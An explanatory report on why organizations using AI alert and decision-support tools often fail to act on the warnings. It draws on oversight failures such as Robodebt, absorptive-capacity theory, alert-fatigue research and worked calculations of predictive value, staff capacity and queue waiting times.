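# Whether organizations that deploy AI can act on its warnings, explanations and escalations

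## What has to happen between an AI warning and a response

Hospitals, banks, schools and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score risks, sort cases and recommend decisions. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what the system proposes before it takes effect. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes two requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. People must be able to override the system, and the deploying organization (the one using it in its own work, whoever built it) must give this job to trained staff with enough authority.

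All of this assumes that the warning reaches someone able to act. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, describes the assumption that when an automated decision goes wrong, a person will be there to correct it or limit the damage. It leaves open whether that person's presence brings real accountability or is mostly symbolic.

Such doubts predate current AI. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, observed that many computer security systems depend on a person for some critical function, and that people often fail at it. She advised designing the person out unless that was impossible or too expensive, in which case the system should be engineered to support the person. When nobody does that engineering, the result is what Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call fictional human oversight: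 a reviewer has a place in the process on paper but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is, but it lists what reviewers can lack: time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives. The organization has to supply all of these except expertise, which belongs mainly to the reviewer.

### Alerts, explanations and escalations

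An alert, or warning, is a message from a system that something may be wrong and may need a response. For example, a bank's fraud software texts a customer about an odd payment, and the customer has to stop what they are doing and decide within a minute or two whether the payment is genuine.

An explanation is information that comes with an output and shows why the system produced it. A loan officer who sees "decline", with irregular income as the reason, has to compare that reason with what she knows about the applicant, perhaps that he fishes for a living and his income is seasonal. To do this, she needs time and knowledge that the system lacks.

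Escalation means passing a case to a person or body with more authority, expertise or means to act. When a bank's chatbot hands an angry customer to a complaints manager, the manager has to take over the whole case and be able to issue a refund.

An organization can do well with warnings, explanations or escalations and badly with the others. A clear explanation doesn't help if nobody saw the alert. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that explanations tend to clarify a system's routine behavior without exposing its limits in unusual cases, where a person is most needed. Staff also escalate problems upward. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe layers of oversight in which a radiologist corrects a single faulty report but escalates a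 recurring fault to the developers or safety officers who can retrain or suspend the tool.

### The chain from signal to action

*Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) divides the path from medical information to benefit into five steps. A clinician interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision, changes the care, and changes the patient's outcome. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Gaube and colleagues look more closely at the person overseeing an AI system. The information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be able to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. Together, the two accounts give eight steps, which are easiest to follow with an example, such as a hospital tool that flags possible bleeding on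 head scans.

1. The system sends a signal. A tool that misses the bleed sends nothing. A tool that registers high uncertainty may also send nothing, if nobody built in a way to hand the case over. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.
2. The signal reaches the right person in time. It can land in a log that nobody reads, or on the screen of a doctor who has gone off shift. With two designated recipients, each may assume that the other has it. Gaube and colleagues found that risk when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system.
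3. That person notices it. People are bad at long stretches of passive watching. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. US investigators also faulted Uber's design, which did too little to guard against distraction.
4. The person understands it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country received scores for the risk of severe partner violence and, by EDPS's account, often lacked the training to interpret them.
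5. The person judges whether the signal is right and what it calls for in this case. A common failure here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. When police in Durham, England, began using a reoffending score in 2017, officers kept the final say but frequently followed the score. (That alone does not prove bias, since the score may often have been right.) Dismissing a true warning is the opposite error.
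6. The person has the authority, the time and the means to respond. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it. Time is a question of response capacity, the number of alerts that staff can properly investigate and act on in a given period. When alerts exceed it, staff need triage: sorting by urgency, so that the most important cases come first.
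7. Someone carries the action out. The radiologist's phone call is worth little if no surgeon is free. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found benefits more consistently where the system's advice led into a fixed course of action with thresholds set beforehand.
8. The result comes back. Without this step the radiologist never learns whether a dismissed flag was a real bleed, and the tool repeats tomorrow the mistake that she corrected today. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore has organizations record and analyze every occasion on which a person overrules the system.

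Losses multiply along such a chain. If each of the seven steps up to the action succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 48% of warnings would lead to action (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). In practice the steps are not independent, because staff on an overloaded ward are likely to notice fewer warnings and to act on fewer of those they notice.

Poland's public employment services failed at several points, and a better screen would have fixed only one of them. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override the category, but EDPS lists several obstacles: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear rules on when to override, and a display that made it hard to tell whether a category fitted the person. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because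 they feared scrutiny from above.

In Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to stop a wrong debt notice. But management's targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices through without proper review. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose conditions for effective oversight EDPS adopts, would attribute this to a lack of "fitting intentions". In their account, an overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant information and self-control, and must also want to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats that motivation as a matter of work design, which employers can change. EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failure, so they don't show how often oversight works.

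### Sensitivity, base rates and overrides

Four numbers describe how well an alert performs. Sensitivity is the share of problems that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that trigger none. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true.

The people who receive alerts experience only the positive predictive value directly. This is the share of alerts that are true, and it can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, a base rate of 2%, and that a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are true, so the positive predictive value is about 16%.

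An override is a recipient's decision to dismiss an alert and carry on, whether rightly or wrongly. In the example, 98 overrides would be correct because the alerts were false. An override can also be right when the alert is true. For example, a doctor may already know that two drugs interact, prescribe both because the alternative is worse, and order blood tests to watch for harm.

Override counts also depend on how a study defines an override. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, include cases where a clinician ignores the alert or clicks "acknowledge" but does nothing it recommends. A study that counts only explicit dismissals will report a lower override rate for the same behavior.

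An override rate alone is therefore hard to interpret. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, give the example of a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior physician who accepts most of them. The specialist may be correctly rejecting bad alerts, and the junior physician may be relying on the system too much. Averaging their override rates would hide both patterns. Very low override rates are also hard to interpret. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality.

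### Three causes of inaction

A warning can go unanswered for at least three different reasons, and they need different remedies. The log often looks the same in each case, with an alert and no response after it.

An alert may be false, late, irrelevant or too vague to act on. Even a rested, well-staffed team would ignore an alert like that, so the remedy is to fix the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should stay out of use until someone has dealt with the risks.

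The person who receives a warning may have alert fatigue, a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to too many alerts or too many poor ones. A nurse with alert fatigue misses good alerts as well as bad ones, so improving one alert among hundreds may not help much.

An organization may be unable to act on a good alert even when an attentive person has read and believed it. Coiera describes such a case in cardiac rehabilitation, where clinical teams received repeated feedback on eighteen measures of their own quality of care. Of 1,000 indicator readings, 614 showed poor performance. The teams chose 379 of those for action and followed through on 31, and outcomes changed in none. Coiera concludes that a better tool would have made no difference, and that the teams might have needed more resources and leadership.

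His diagnosis rests partly on scores for how much clinicians valued each step, which he supplies as a worked example. The original study also found that the teams did not focus on the areas where they performed worst, so their judgment was part of the problem. But after deciding on improvements, the teams failed to carry out more than nine in ten of them, which bad alerts or tired readers would not explain very well.

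Research has often not distinguished between these causes. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

High override rates do not prove that clinicians have alert fatigue, and Ray and colleagues use a study of medication alerts to explain why. If fatigue were the main cause, clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at similar rates. In that study the rates varied considerably by type, and drug interaction warnings had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Misjudgment or bad design would explain this pattern better than fatigue. The standard cure for fatigue is to make alerts more selective. If fatigue is not the problem,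 that could suppress warnings that patients needed, when stating the danger more plainly would have worked better.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. Nobody has validated the measure yet. It also needs a record from before the fatigue began, which a hospital that has used alerts for fifteen years may not have. The causes of poor responses also contribute to one another, since false alerts wear people out, and good alerts that an understaffed department can never answer presumably do too.

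### What each kind of evidence can show

Organizational theory examines why institutions fail to use information already available to them. Its main terms are absorptive capacity and organizational readiness. Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. Organizational readiness is how committed an organization's members are to a change and how able they are to carry it out. Mathematical models can show what must follow when alerts outnumber the people available to answer them, but the results hold only as far as the models' assumptions do. Laboratory experiments can isolate what makes a person notice or believe a warning, but participants are usually free of workplace pressures such as running a hospital ward or fearing a manager.

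Randomized hospital trials test an alert together with the ward staff's response to it, so they can show whether the alert changed what happened to patients at a particular hospital. When patient outcomes don't change, the trial alone rarely shows which step failed.

Kirchhoff and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that develops diagnostic software, propose that systems in use log whether each alert was available, who saw it, what that person did and what happened to the patient. Such logs can show which step between warning and response failed, but they cannot establish that the alert caused the outcome, so Kirchhoff and colleagues call for trials or other controlled comparisons to test that.

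Case reports reveal more about motives and office politics than any log, but they usually come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often problems occur. Studies of redesigned alerts most directly address what an organization should change. Many of them measure success by how many alerts were eliminated, but having fewer alerts is an improvement only if people still respond correctly when they need to.

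## What research on organizations says about absorbing new information

Coiera's cardiac rehabilitation teams knew where they were performing badly and chose what to improve, but carried out fewer than one in ten of their own decisions. Management researchers have studied failures like this for decades, mostly in companies trying to adopt new technology. One of their most cited ideas is absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed in *Absorptive Capacity* to explain how firms put outside information to commercial use.

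A hospital has different aims but must also recognize, take in and apply new information. Suppose a journal reports that a common sepsis score misses more cases among older patients. Someone at the hospital has to realize that the finding applies to their own tool, work out what it means for their wards, and then change the alert threshold or how nurses use the tool.

### Why prior knowledge matters

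Cohen and Levinthal argued that absorptive capacity depends largely on what an organization already knows about related subjects. They drew on psychological research on memory, according to which people learn new things by linking them to what they already know. In one study they cite, students who knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first programming language, partly because the Pascal students had a better grasp of general programming concepts.

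By this account, people need practice and effort before they can use what they have seen, and brief exposure does little. An experienced nurse who reads "high risk of sepsis" can connect it with patients she has treated, but a benefits officer who reads "anomaly score 0.91" on a claim may have nothing to connect it with. She won't learn much from another hundred scores unless someone explains what the system measures and shows her how some earlier cases turned out.

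### Gatekeepers and their limits

The person who receives information is often not the person who can use it, so an organization's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can learn. Cohen and Levinthal describe gatekeepers, staff who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. In a hospital, a gatekeeper might be a doctor with some training in statistics who reads the vendor's technical notes and tells ward staff what has changed.

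Gatekeepers help most when outside information is hard for everyone else to follow. But their colleagues still need enough background to understand the gatekeeper's explanation, so even a very capable gatekeeper can't make up for a department that knows nothing about the subject. Relying on one person also works badly when technology is changing fast and nobody can predict which unit new information will be relevant to. In that situation, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of people to outside information.

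That advice should be applied carefully to alerts, because Gaube and colleagues found that two recipients may each assume the other is dealing with a case. A hospital could send news about a tool to many people but name one person to answer each alert.

Staff also need to know who knows what. A reviewer who can't judge a flag can still respond well if she knows which colleague to phone. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that an organization can quickly buy this knowledge by hiring experts or consultants, because much of it concerns the organization's own routines and people learn it only by working there. A newly hired data scientist may understand the sepsis model perfectly but not know that the night shift enters blood results two hours late.

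### How early neglect compounds

A firm that stops investing in knowledge of a fast-moving field may never catch up, however valuable later information is. Cohen and Levinthal call this extreme case "lockout" and give two reasons why it can happen, even though each of the firm's decisions may be rational. First, a firm without expertise doesn't understand the signals that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to invest. Second, new knowledge builds on old, so starting late costs more, which can put the firm off even after it has noticed the opportunity.

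Something similar could happen with AI oversight. A clinic that never checks its risk model finds no errors in it, so it sees little reason to pay someone to check. Cohen and Levinthal also expect organizations with little absorptive capacity to look for alternatives only after they fail on some measure they already track, so the clinic might review the model only after a patient has died.

The evidence for absorptive capacity is less direct than the idea's influence suggests. Cohen and Levinthal drew much of their argument from other people's research on memory, communication and innovation. For their own statistical test, they used spending on research and development (R&D), reasoning that if absorptive capacity matters, firms with stronger incentives to learn should adjust their R&D spending accordingly. This is a sensible test of how firms invest, but it doesn't show where information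 gets lost within an organization.

### Having information and using it

Zahra and George (2002), in a later paper also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, separated potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, from realized capacity, the ability to transform and use it. The distinction fits AI warnings well. A radiology department may understand every flag it receives and still be unable to rearrange the day's scans. Such a department has high potential capacity but low realized capacity, so more training in how to read the flags wouldn't help.

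Zahra and George also described activation triggers, such as an internal crisis or a change in the market, which start the process of absorbing knowledge. In their account, social integration mechanisms, such as regular meetings between departments, carry knowledge to people who can use it.

*Absorptive Capacity* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008) describes how a sudden crisis triggered changes at an English hospital trust with 2,500 employees. In 2002 the trust's government performance rating fell from two stars to none, and its chief executive left. The permanent successor arrived in June 2003 and dismissed more than half of the directors within three days. She hired people with good outside contacts, including the head of the unit that collected performance data from every trust in the region. In her first two months she interviewed most of the trust's 120 consultants (senior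 doctors). She also met clinical directors monthly, and on Mondays the top managers shared what they had heard inside and outside the trust. The trust gained one star in 2004 and another in 2005.

This study covers one hospital with no comparison, and the rating is an imperfect measure of learning. The new directors had inside knowledge of the rating system and, Easterby-Smith and colleagues report, knew how to influence what important outsiders thought of the trust. This knowledge may explain some of the improvement. One general manager thought the trust was mostly copying a neighboring trust rather than learning from it, although copying a good practice may be enough for patients.

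Easterby-Smith and colleagues mainly criticized earlier research for ignoring power. They followed an internet company that had bought a competitor with a better way of looking after existing customers. The training manager wanted to adopt it, but the sales manager, whose staff worked by cold calling, did not. The company adopted the new method only after the training manager had won over senior management, and the sales manager left. Researchers at a chemical plant asked for money from a corporate fund for ideas outside the normal program. Head office turned them down, partly because its own scientists had tried something similar 10 to 15 years before and failed.

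In each case people understood the information well enough but disagreed because it threatened somebody's position or contradicted their experience. AI warnings can also have these effects. If a tool flags too many early discharges, that reflects badly on the doctors who signed them, and those doctors may have more say over the tool's future than the people who monitor it. The Polish managers who discouraged overrides for fear of scrutiny had a similar conflict of interest.

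### A concept that is hard to measure

Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analyzed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had come to take the existence and meaning of absorptive capacity for granted. According to Easterby-Smith and colleagues' account of the review, only 64 of the papers discussed the concept fully, and four seriously tried to extend it. Lane and colleagues also criticized the research for focusing narrowly on R&D. Easterby-Smith and colleagues partly blamed the use of questionnaires and statistics, which are better for testing a theory than for developing one.

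Measuring absorptive capacity loosely makes circular explanations easy. If a hospital ignores good warnings, an observer can say that it lacks absorptive capacity and then cite the ignored warnings as evidence. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the capacity separately from the result. A hospital could record how many staff can explain what a score means, how long a question takes to reach someone who can answer it, and whether anyone has the authority to change a threshold. It could then check whether those measures predict what happens to the next hundred alerts.

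### Why good practices fail to spread

Information can get stuck even within a single organization. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied why a practice that works well in one part of a company often fails to spread to the others. Managers usually blamed motivation: jealousy between divisions, weak incentives, or reluctance to use an idea from elsewhere.

Szulanski surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, about transfers of practices from one unit to another. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire to the unit that already used the practice, one to the unit receiving it, and one to a third party. The 271 returned questionnaires covered 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures and ways for staff to appraise their managers. He then used canonical correlation, which weights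 a set of possible barriers and a set of difficulties during the transfer so that the two weighted mixes correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation was 0.87. In the table, a larger positive weight means that the barrier was more strongly associated with difficulty, after allowing for the other barriers.

| Barrier | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | The receiving unit can't identify, value or apply the new knowledge | 0.53 |
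| Causal ambiguity | People don't fully understand why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | The two units are distant and communicate with difficulty | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | The receiving unit doesn't want the practice | 0.18 |
| Barren context | The wider organization gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | The practice has no clear record of success | 0.09 |
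| Source seen as unreliable | The receiving unit doesn't trust the other unit's expertise | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | The unit with the practice doesn't want to share it | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | The receiving unit has trouble making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The three largest barriers all concern knowledge or the relationships through which people get it, and Szulanski concluded that incentives alone were a poor remedy. He suggested putting more effort into improving units' ability to learn, building closer relationships between them, and understanding why a practice works.

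The negative weight at the bottom means that units that were good at making practices routine had more trouble with the transfer. Szulanski asked about transfers only four to eight months after the first day of use, and he suggests that these units had not yet unlearned their old routines. A ward with a well-drilled way of spotting deteriorating patients might struggle with a new alert for the same reason.

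The ranking calls for some caution because the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, as many respondents left questions about the outcome blank. A second analysis left those questions out and used 142 questionnaires. The same three barriers ranked highest, but Szulanski thought the sample was too small to rank the rest. The data are correlational, and abandoned transfers were hard to find. He had also chosen companies that were keen to spread good practices, which may have made motivation look less important than it is elsewhere.

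Another problem is that respondents already knew how the transfer had gone when they rated the receiving unit's ability. Someone who has just been through a difficult transfer is likely to rate the recipient as less able, whatever caused the difficulty. Asking three parties reduces the effect of any one person's grudge but doesn't remove this bias.

Adapting a practice to its new setting can make it harder to transfer. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analyzed 122 transfers of practices within companies and found, contrary to their expectations, that adaptation made transfers across national borders more difficult. They studied the difficulty of the transfer, so an adapted practice may still work better in the end. But a hospital group that lets each site rewrite its alert procedure has reason to expect more trouble at the start.

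### Readiness as a shared belief

Absorptive capacity mainly concerns what people know and how knowledge moves between them. *A Theory of Organizational Readiness for Change* (Weiner, 2009) treats readiness as a state of mind that an organization's members share. Readiness consists of change commitment, which is their resolve to carry out a change, and change efficacy, which is their belief that together they can do it.

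In Weiner's account, commitment depends on how much people value the change. Efficacy depends on whether they know what the work involves, whether they think they have the staff, money and time, and whether the moment seems right. When both are high, he expects people to try harder, cooperate more and keep going after setbacks. The theory is meant for changes that many people must make together, such as responding to a sepsis alert when a nurse has to call a doctor, the doctor has to order antibiotics and the pharmacy has to send them quickly.

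Because both parts are beliefs, a ward can be ready in Weiner's sense and still not have enough nurses. Staff can also be mistaken about the tool itself. Übellacker interviewed seven experts on introducing AI for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) and concluded that direct experience of a system's limits gives people more realistic expectations and more trust, mainly when colleagues help them interpret what they see. Seven interviews are too few to establish how often this happens. If it holds, letting nurses see a tool's false alarms and missed cases before launch would prepare them better than a demonstration in which everything works.

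Much recent research on readiness for AI is about how to get employees to use it. In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) reviewed 197 articles and distinguished between willingness to use AI, the decision to adopt it, and actual use. They conclude that adoption doesn't guarantee meaningful use and that success depends on how organizations redesign processes, roles and routines. They cite a McKinsey report in which about 90% of companies had invested in AI but fewer than 40% reported measurable gains.

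Increasing the use of AI is a poor goal for oversight, though. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell found that trust was the most frequently identified predictor of adoption, but a reviewer who trusts a system completely will also accept its mistakes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, argue more broadly that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. The gap between investment and gains is consistent with that view, although some of the tools may not have been good enough. If the argument is right, a hospital could buy a much better model next year and see little change in how quickly its staff respond to warnings.

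### How AI changes absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people do the learning. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and Machines*, argues that this no longer holds where AI systems find patterns in data by themselves. He mapped earlier research on AI and knowledge in firms, then conducted 40 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each with managers and technical staff at eight Italian companies that treat AI as a core asset. All eight had fewer than 250 employees.

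Pedota proposes four additions to the theory. The first is a firm's "data heritage", all the data it has accumulated, which affects what its AI systems can learn next. The second is the work of collecting and managing that data, which competes for money and time with acquiring ordinary knowledge. The third is AI's ability to store some of the know-how that experienced people find hard to put into words, so that others can use it. The fourth is "cognitive duality", the ability to combine knowledge of a field with knowledge of AI. One person may have both, but more often specialists in each have to work closely together.

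Cognitive duality matters most for warnings. One company's technology chief told Pedota that firms need to be careful once they start to trust an algorithm, because conditions change and the algorithm may misinterpret them. Someone who knows the field is likely to notice strange outputs, and someone who knows the model can work out what caused them. If a bank's fraud analysts never talk to its data scientists, the bank may leave a failing model in place for months even if it has all the knowledge it needs.

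Pedota believes that data can help a firm learn outside the fields it already knows, which would loosen the link Cohen and Levinthal drew between what a firm knows and what it can learn. But he also says that people still need expertise in the field to recognize anomalies and judge what the AI has found. A firm's systems may therefore produce findings about an unfamiliar subject that its staff cannot assess for accuracy. Similarly, if a firm stores an expert's know-how in a model and the expert then leaves, it may have nobody who can tell when the model is wrong.

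Pedota's interviews are better for generating ideas than for testing them. All eight companies sell AI as well as use it, so their staff have reasons to describe it favorably. Pedota cautions that the results may not apply to very large firms, low-tech industries or other countries. The results may also not apply to organizations that aren't built around AI, such as a rural hospital that buys one alert system from a vendor.

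### What hospitals and doctors report

Hospitals differ widely in how far they check the models they use. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of the hospitals surveyed, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. So about 40% of all the hospitals surveyed both used predictive models and had checked their accuracy locally.

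Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. This is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal would predict, since building a model gives a hospital the skills to check one, but money could also explain much of the pattern. Either way, a poor independent hospital that buys a finished model is less likely to find out if the model works badly on its patients.

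The survey recorded what hospitals said they did. A hospital that reported evaluating its models could have meant a continuous audit or a single check at launch, and the person who answered may not have known which. The percentages also don't show what happened after an evaluation, so a hospital that found a serious fault and did nothing would count the same as one that switched the model off. The figures are three years old, and hospitals have probably bought many more tools since.

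*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of what general practitioners (GPs) think of alerts and reminders. Five came from the UK and the others from Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2021 and mostly concerned conventional software rather than AI.

Most of these GPs were not hostile to alerts. In five of the studies, they said that alerts could make care safer by prompting them to reconsider a decision, but they also stressed the need for training. One British GP said that new tools often appear before anyone has explained them and that, with luck, a launch event follows six months later. In Weiner's terms, these doctors were fairly committed but doubted that they could act on the alerts.

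GPs often had good reason to ignore computer prompts. One described working through three or four of the six or seven reminders for a patient, then skipping one about anticoagulant drugs because it would take another five or ten minutes. Another had a computer so slow that it was easy to pick the wrong item from a list. A third could dismiss a warning only by stating what action had been taken, such as calling an ambulance, and began to wonder whether not having called one made them a bad doctor. Better knowledge would have done little for the first two, because one needed a longer appointment and the other needed a faster computer.

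Bad experiences may also affect how doctors receive the next tool. In two of the studies, GPs whose earlier systems had failed remained cynical about new ones. That would be consistent with early failures lowering commitment and making later alerts less effective. But Gani and colleagues reviewed what doctors said about alerts, and didn't follow the same doctors over years. A GP who says she now ignores more alerts may be right, or she may mainly remember the annoying ones. To find out, researchers would need records of which alerts she saw, what she did, and whether she was correct.

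### From years of learning to minutes of response

None of these studies compared an organization's absorptive capacity or readiness with how well its staff responded to alerts, so applying the theory to AI warnings is an inference. The largest difference is the time available, since a company may spend years learning a new technology, while a nurse who gets a sepsis alert may have minutes to respond. She can't acquire background knowledge in that time, so she has to use what she and the hospital already know, including whom to call.

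Much of the theory carries over for that reason. Prior knowledge, good relationships between departments and clear authority all have to exist before the alert arrives. The slower decisions about alerts also resemble those Cohen and Levinthal had in mind, such as whether a hospital should buy a tool, where to set its threshold, who should receive its warnings and what to change after a bad month. These decisions take weeks or years, and gatekeepers, office politics and early neglect can affect them all.

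Szulanski describes a fairly short period after a practice goes into use when people can still fix unexpected problems, before it becomes routine. This suggests having the vendor, data staff and ward staff meet often in the first weeks of a new alert. If they wait for the annual review, nurses may already be in the habit of dismissing it.

The theory is less helpful for deciding whether a particular alert deserves attention, because Cohen and Levinthal write mainly about valuable knowledge that firms fail to use. In the earlier example of a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only 16% of the alerts were true. Staff who acted fully on every alert would waste most of their effort, so an organization that absorbs every signal isn't necessarily doing well. A department may also understand its alerts perfectly but lack the staff to act on them, for example if it has one doctor for forty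 patients.

Alerts also differ from new production methods in that they keep being repeated after people have learned from them. One GP in Gani and colleagues' review had seen some prescribing warnings so often that they knew the content of each before it appeared. The GP rightly saw this as a benefit, having learned something useful from the warnings. But from then on, the same warnings interrupted a doctor who already knew the answer, and took up attention that less familiar ones might have needed.

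## The arithmetic of alerts and limited staff

Before buying an alert tool, a hospital can estimate how many sick patients the alerts will help staff find. The hospital needs to know how common the condition is, how accurate the tool is, and how many alerts its staff can investigate in a day. The calculation is short and shows why a more sensitive tool may hardly help a busy ward.

### From base rate to positive predictive value

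Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have a dangerous condition, and suppose that a hospital screens that many every day with a tool whose sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%. Specificity is still 90%, so staff receive 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 14%. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

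Odds make the same calculation easier to follow. Before any alert, the odds that a patient has the condition are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alert multiplies these odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds become 8 to 49, which is again a probability of 14%.

Raising sensitivity to 90% would increase the multiplier only from 8 to 9, but raising specificity to 95% would halve the false positive rate and double the multiplier to 16. The share of alerts that are true also depends heavily on the base rate. In an intensive care unit where 10% of patients have the condition, 47% of the same tool's alerts would be true, so a hospital shouldn't expect a figure from intensive care to hold on its general wards.

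### When staff can investigate only some alerts

If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, 114 alerts take 19 hours. One nurse can get through about 40 in a shift. If she picks them at random, she reaches about 5.6 of the 20 sick patients (40 × 16/114). The tool has a sensitivity of 80%, but the hospital investigates only 28% of those patients.

The table compares four ways to improve on this.

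| Change | Alerts a day | Share true | Alerts investigated | Cases reached, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 14% | 40 | 5.6 |
| Raise sensitivity to 90% | 116 | 16% | 40 | 6.2 |
| Raise specificity to 95% | 65 | 25% | 40 | 9.8 |
| Double the staff | 114 | 14% | 80 | 11.2 |
| Rank alerts by risk | 114 | 14% | 40 | about 11.8 |

Higher sensitivity adds two true alerts to a list the nurse already can't finish, so she reaches less than one extra case a day. Ranking the alerts does slightly better than hiring a second nurse, but this depends on how well the risk scores separate true alerts from false ones. The table assumes that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the tool's sensitivity and specificity. A perfect ranking would put all 16 true alerts among the first 40, while an uninformative one would do no better than chance.

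Investigating the 40 highest scores is the same as raising the alert threshold until only 40 patients exceed it. The tool's sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 59%, but the nurse would find twice as many sick patients as before. The same reasoning supports alert budgets, which cap how many alerts a team may receive. Once patients are ranked, a second nurse would find only about three more cases, because the first would already have investigated the patients most likely to be sick.

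A better model can also help when capacity is fixed, if staff use it to choose whom to see. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models for predicting which patients would return to hospital, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.73. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who returns a higher score than a random patient who doesn't.) Providers saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the better one predicted many more readmissions and saved more money.

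The priorities change if staff have time for every alert. Raising sensitivity would then find two more cases a day, while raising specificity would find no additional cases but save about eight hours of work. In this example, if alerts are not ranked, the more sensitive tool finds more cases than the more specific one once staff can investigate about 103 alerts a day. A hospital should therefore measure how many alerts its staff can investigate before deciding which improvement to ask a vendor for.

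### How long an alert waits

Even a team that can handle the day's total may respond too late, because alerts come in bunches. The simplest mathematical queue has one reviewer and random arrivals. If λ is the average number of alerts arriving per hour and μ is the average number the reviewer can complete per hour, the mean wait before a review begins is:

Mean wait = λ / [μ × (μ − λ)]

If each alert takes ten minutes to handle, μ is 6 an hour. The mean wait is 10 minutes with 3 alerts an hour, 50 minutes with 5, and 190 minutes with 5.7. Increasing alerts by 14%, from 5 to 5.7 an hour, therefore makes the mean wait almost four times as long. Above 6 an hour, the backlog grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

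Waits grow so quickly because a reviewer can't work on alerts before they arrive. A quiet hour between two and three o'clock doesn't help her with the eight alerts that arrive after three. The busier she is on average, the less spare time she has to clear a backlog.

Mathematicians call this the M/M/1 queue, and the formula holds only under fairly strict assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
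- Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- The reviewer takes alerts in order, never goes on a break and works no more slowly when tired.
- Nobody withdraws an alert, however long it has waited.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle into a steady pattern.

Real wards violate most of these assumptions. Blood results may come back in batches, for example, making waits longer than the formula predicts. But if every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean wait at 5 alerts an hour would be 25 minutes instead of 50.

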